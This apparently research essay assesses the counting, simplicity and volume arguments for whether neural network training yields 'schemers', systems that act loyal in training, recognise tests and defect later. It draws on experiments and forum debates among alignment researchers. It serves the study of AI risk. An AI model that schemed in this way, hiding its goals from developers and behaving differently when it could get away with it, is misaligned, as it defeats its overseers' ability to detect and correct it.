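Support for proportional sampling is mixed. SGD found the common functions on MNIST roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, but trained networks clearly outperformed typical random ones in the guess-and-check experiments and in the counts of binary networks. A weaker premise might be enough to predict schemers. SGD could depart far from proportional sampling and still nearly always produce a schemer if schemers had 2<sup>1,000</sup> times the volume of loyal systems, but if they had only ten times the volume, even a departure of the size seen on MNIST could reverse the odds.

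The link between volume and simplicity has better support, but the argument needs simple functions to have large volumes, and the link does not guarantee that. A reader raised this problem when Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, introduced the results on a forum for alignment researchers. Skalse gave an example of a simple function with little volume. Copying a binary number from input to output takes a very short program, but a plain fully connected network trained to do this on odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. Every odd binary number ends in 1, so the network can fit the training data by always giving 1 as the last digit.

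Another participant argued that the relevant kind of simplicity is closer to smoothness, where similar inputs get similar answers. A preference for smooth functions helps a network fill the gaps between its training examples, but may not help in situations unlike any of them. A third objected that the theory starts by assuming every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, and that almost any method that treats similar inputs alike will seem to prefer simplicity by comparison. Skalse replied that most measures of complexity roughly agree, so a result that holds for several of them probably holds for the right one.

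That defence is fair for labellings of images or binary inputs, where researchers have calculated several measures of complexity, but much weaker for goals, where they have calculated none. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* stresses that "complexity" here means the length of a hypothetical program that would compute the same outputs as the network. A rule that depends only on whether an image has an even number of black pixels, for example, has a short program. But we can't infer from the short program for a list of labels whether the network that produced them has a goal, or how long a description of that goal would be.

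Hubinger, who also took part in the discussion, thought the results were strong evidence that researchers should look for inductive bias in the architecture rather than in SGD, but wondered whether this would hold at larger scales. Carlsmith was more cautious about the theory. He suspected that the coding-theorem bound only restates "probable" as "simple", and he found the Lempel-Ziv complexity measurements more informative.

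### One likely goal against many unlikely ones

Even if every simple goal had a large volume, training might still usually produce a more complex one. Suppose a loyal goal has a prior probability of 2<sup>-100</sup>, and there are 2<sup>30</sup> scheming goals, about a billion, with a prior of 2<sup>-120</sup> each. All of them fit the training data. The loyal goal is about a million times likelier than any one of its rivals. But the rivals together have a prior of

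$$2^{30} \times 2^{-120} = 2^{-90},$$

which is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times that of the loyal goal. If training samples by volume, only about one run in 1,025 produces the loyal system.

In general, if there are *N* rivals and each takes Δ more bits to specify than the loyal goal, the odds of getting a rival are

$$N \times 2^{-\Delta} \text{ to } 1.$$

In the example, Δ is 20. If it were 40, with the same number of rivals, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the loyal system. People who expect loyal systems can correctly point out that the loyal goal is the most likely single goal in the example. But the scheming goals are more likely in total, and only the total predicts what kind of system training will produce.

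Both outcomes occur in real networks. The chaotic tanh networks ended up with complex functions because there were so many of them. Ordinary image classifiers end up with good functions even though bad ones vastly outnumber them. Nobody knows *N* or Δ for the goals of an AI system.

Hubinger compares the simplest goal of each kind as an approximation to comparing each kind's total probability. In the example, this gives the wrong answer, the loyal system, because it leaves out a factor of 2<sup>30</sup>. The approximation works only if each goal's probability falls faster with complexity than the number of goals rises.

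The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes defended the link between counting and simplicity in a later exchange under Belrose and Pope's essay, calling them two sides of the same coin. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program's text stops there, the random bits that follow serve as the goal. In the example, a shared description of 90 bits followed by 30 arbitrary bits would give 2<sup>30</sup> scheming goals of 120 bits each. The loyal goal takes 100 bits, so it is longer than the shared description but shorter than the full description of any scheming goal. Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of its members.

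Byrnes's version also requires networks to have spare weights in which arbitrary values could specify a goal. The proofs about small teachers rely on spare weights too, but those weights never affect the output. A schemer's spare weights would have to have no effect during training but determine the system's behavior afterwards. Nobody has shown that networks have many such weights.

### Counting functions or counting weights

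Belrose and Pope object that the same style of counting would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that Caballero and co-authors trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 pairs. A function that fits the training set can give any of the 19,999 answers to each remaining pair. If all these functions were equally likely, the network would get about one new pair in 20,000 right. But networks trained on this problem do generalise to new pairs.

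They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability if you have no reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how you divide up the outcomes. If you applied the principle to the orientations of a die rather than its six faces, you would expect dice to often come to rest on a corner.

Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs that implement them. For example, suppose a program has 1,000 bits of space and the data lie on a straight line. A rule for the line takes 50 bits and the other 950 can be anything, so 2<sup>950</sup> programs implement it. A table of the memorised points takes 600 bits, which leaves at most 2<sup>400</sup> programs, even if the spare bits are used to set the values between the points. More programs therefore implement the line, even though more functions memorise the points.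 Small teachers have a large volume in parameter space for the same reason.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked how Hubinger's own argument could be about weights when Hubinger had said in the talk that there is only one perfectly aligned system. Reordering a network's hidden units already gives a great many weight settings that compute the same function. Hubinger answered that this was a simplification for a talk, and that counting over real parameter space would be better but nobody understands that space well enough to do it. Turner took much the same view. Belrose replied that weighting by the distribution of starting weights does not use indifference, and so should not be called a counting argument.

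Hubinger's reply answers the parody well. The experiments with random weights support it, since a typical network that fits the training data generalises far better than a typical function that fits it. But the reply undermines the counting argument for schemers, because a long list of possible goals gives only *N* and leaves out each goal's volume in parameter space.

Carlsmith had already rejected the step from "there are more schemers" to "training probably selects one". If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose Mexican. He relies instead on a looser argument, that many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. Belrose and Pope reply that this still applies the principle of indifference, only to a vaguer list of goals. They have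 a point, although Carlsmith presents the argument as an informal intuition rather than a way to calculate a probability.

In the exchange under their essay, which ran from late 2025 into 2026, Zack Davis, who writes on the forum, returned to this question by asking what counting goals adds once each goal has a weight. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly all possible values for its bias are wrong, but you can still be confident that it is close to 0.6. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, answered that you multiply the number of goals by their probabilities, and that under any reasonable weighting the unwanted goals still have far more of the total. Davis replied that the same reasoning would seem to rule out much that deep learning does well, such as producing assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training. Habryka may be right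 about goals, but his claim needs an estimate of their volumes, which no one in the exchange had.

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares such arguments to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because almost none of the possible proteins work. The comparison is fair for arguments that ignore selection. The argument for scheming allows for some selection, because it counts only systems that do well in training, but it still needs an account of how training selects among those systems.

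### How much simpler would a schemer's goal be?

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many weights a simpler goal would save. If a network with a trillion weights uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the network. But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty, because it has to know what its developers want in order to imitate it. A simpler goal therefore saves weights only in specifying which concept the network uses as its goal.

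Fifty bits are enough to specify any one of 2<sup>50</sup> concepts. At one weight per bit, that takes 50 weights, a twenty-billionth of the network, so Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

That conclusion depends on why training favours simplicity. If simpler goals help because they free weights for other uses, 50 weights out of a trillion hardly matter. But if training samples by volume, each bit that random weights must get right halves the probability, so 50 bits make a difference of a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Hubinger measures the problem in bits "underwater", and says that ten bits might be easy to overcome while 10,000 might require fundamental changes to training. In the example with a billion rivals, the loyal system is ten bits underwater.

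Fifty bits is an upper limit on the information needed to point to a concept, not an estimate of the difference between two goals. A schemer's elaborate reasoning about when to cooperate might also need extra weights, which could cancel the advantage of a simpler goal. Carlsmith also notes that giving simplicity this much weight leads to an odd prediction. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a system with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training.

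Belrose and Pope question whether a trained network has a separate goal to compare. In their view, networks learn many habits that depend on the situation, and "goal" is a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. They expect training to produce these habits instead of a general planner with a replaceable goal, because keeping the planner and the goal separate is inefficient. If they are right, the length of a schemer's goal cannot support the claim that a schemer is simpler.

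A volume argument could still be made without referring to goals, by comparing the total volume of networks that behave well in training and badly afterwards with the volume of those that behave well throughout. Belrose and Pope expect this comparison to favour good behaviour, because networks tend to compute functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, and a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with behaving badly. This is plausible but not decisive, because a useful language model already has to respond sharply to small changes, such as the word "not" in an instruction.

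The closest experimental evidence comes from EleutherAI, which tried to identify misaligned language models by adding noise to their weights. The researchers expected misaligned models to occupy smaller volumes of parameter space, but they did not find this. They measured only the region around each model, however, and the misaligned models had been deliberately trained to misbehave, so the result is weak evidence about what training would produce by itself.

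### Would a schemer fit the data equally well?

A small difference in training performance could outweigh a large difference in volume. Suppose a schemer's extra reasoning makes it 0.1 per cent less likely than a loyal system to get each training example right. Its probability of getting all of *m* examples right is then 0.999<sup>m</sup> times the loyal system's. About 6,900 examples would cancel a ten-bit advantage in volume for the schemer, and about 35,000 would cancel a 50-bit advantage.

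Carlsmith makes a similar point with a more extreme case, in which there are 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities, 100 extra steps would be enough to select a non-schemer. This works only if something in training favours the non-schemer. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning a schemer has to do might put it at a disadvantage, and guesses that this outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. But if the schemer performs exactly as well, more data of the same kind will not help select the non-schemer.

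Davis and Byrnes disagreed about a case where extra data did help. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and co-authors trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Davis takes this as a sign that training picks the simple rule people intended.

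Byrnes replied that the agent was far too limited to scheme. Moving the coin rules out the goal "go right" because an agent with that goal then misses the coin. It does not rule out any goal for a system that knows it is in training and collects coins to look loyal. Byrnes is right that the game cannot settle the question, but assumes a system that can already deceive effectively. Whether the system's goals would be fixed before it could deceive depends on the order in which it learns things, which an argument from volume leaves out.

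### What 100 test images leave out

A more basic problem is that even the experiments that best support proportional sampling could count a loyal system and a schemer as the same function. Mingard and colleagues defined a function by its labels on a small set of test images from the same source as the training images. The two systems might give identical answers on every such input and differ only when the schemer has a real chance to act on its goal.

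Suppose a set of test labels has probability 0.7 under both the posterior and SGD. The invented figures below split that 0.7 according to what the network does in an unusual situation outside the test set.

| Behaviour in the unusual situation | Posterior probability | Training probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Defects | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total for this set of test labels | 0.7 | 0.7 |

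The experiment would show a perfect match even though SGD produced a defecting network six times as often as proportional sampling predicts, because the total probabilities do not show how much of each comes from networks that defect.

A larger test set of the same kind would help very little. If the unusual situation made up one input in a million, 100 random test inputs would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including it, and 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance. If the situation never occurred in the source of the test data, a test set of any size would miss it.

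An experimenter could add such inputs on purpose, such as images of the coloured shapes with the colours swapped. They could then use guess and check on a small training set to estimate the volumes of the colour rule and the shape rule, and see whether SGD finds the two rules in the same proportions. This would test the premise about sampling on two rules that both fit the data, which the MNIST experiments did not do. A similar test for a schemer would be much harder to run, because the developers may not know which situations matter, and a capable schemer might recognise a test.

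The obstacle to defining a system by its behaviour is choosing the inputs. Belrose and Pope argue that a difference in goals would have no practical consequences if it made no difference to behaviour in any possible scenario. A function defined on every input would therefore be detailed enough to capture any difference in goals that matters in practice, but nobody can measure such a function for a system of useful size.

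### Starting from a pretrained network

The prior in these experiments comes from random weights, but developers do not usually begin a language model's goal-directed training from random weights. They first pretrain the model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune the same network, for example with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Both Hubinger and Carlsmith have this kind of training in mind.

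A defender of the volume argument could say that the order makes no difference. If pretraining sampled exactly from the posterior given the text, and fine-tuning then did the same given its own data, the result would be the posterior for both sets together. For any function that fits everything,

$$P_B(f\,|\,S_{\text{pre}}, S_{\text{fine}}) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S_{\text{pre}}, S_{\text{fine}})},$$

and *P*(*f*) is still the chance that random weights compute it.

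But developers begin fine-tuning from one pretrained network, not from a new draw each time, and fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, so it may never reach distant parts of parameter space. Suppose loyal systems fill 90 per cent of the volume that fits both sets of data, but only 20 per cent of the part within reach of the pretrained network. If fine-tuning samples by volume within that reach, four runs in five will produce a system that is not loyal. The relevant prior is therefore the distribution of functions near the pretrained network, which none of the comparisons with SGD measured.

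Pretraining also changes which goals are easy to specify. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone would not produce a schemer, because predicting text is a very simple objective, but is more worried about fine-tuning for something as complicated as human approval. When fine-tuning starts, the network may already have detailed concepts of honesty, approval and its own training, so a goal that would take millions of weights to build from scratch may need only a small change to the network.

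Reinforcement learning differs even more from the experiments. The system's actions determine which situations it trains on, so there is no fixed training set, and it receives a score instead of a correct label. A posterior that includes every network with no training errors and excludes all others does not describe this kind of training well.

### What the evidence can still settle

The experiments could still help decide whether the order of learning or the final volume matters more. Hubinger has a separate argument for the case where order matters. Early in training, a system learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right" instead of "get the coin". If it learns how its training works before those substitutes become accurate, gradient descent can improve its performance by turning them into long-term goals. The system then has a reason to do whatever its training rewards,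 so correcting its goals would not improve its performance further. This argument does not use volume, so evidence against proportional sampling would not weaken it.

Proportional sampling is also distinct from low path dependence. Mingard and colleagues' MNIST runs followed the posterior fairly closely, yet ended at hundreds of different functions. By contrast, when Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks, the starting point hardly mattered, but the trained networks still generalised much better than typical random ones. Hubinger's case for low path dependence could therefore hold even if proportional sampling fails. The simplicity argument would then need evidence about the bias of SGD itself.

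Researchers could test whether early learning or final volume decides the outcome by stopping a network partway through training, making many copies, and finishing each copy's training with different batches. The copies should end up as varied as networks trained from scratch if only the final volume matters, and more alike if early learning matters. If early learning decides the outcome, examining and correcting a system's goals before it can deceive anyone could work well, and Hubinger recommends using interpretability tools this way. If volume decides it, developers would have to change the architecture, the starting weights or the training data.

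Random networks that fit a few hundred digits do far better on new digits than they would if every fitting function were equally likely, so counting functions is the wrong way to predict which ones will turn up, even without SGD. That removes the simplest argument for expecting schemers, but the argument's failure is not evidence of safety. Either side would now need to estimate how much of the parameter space near a pretrained network is occupied by the kind of system it predicts, and how far SGD's results depart from what that volume would suggest.
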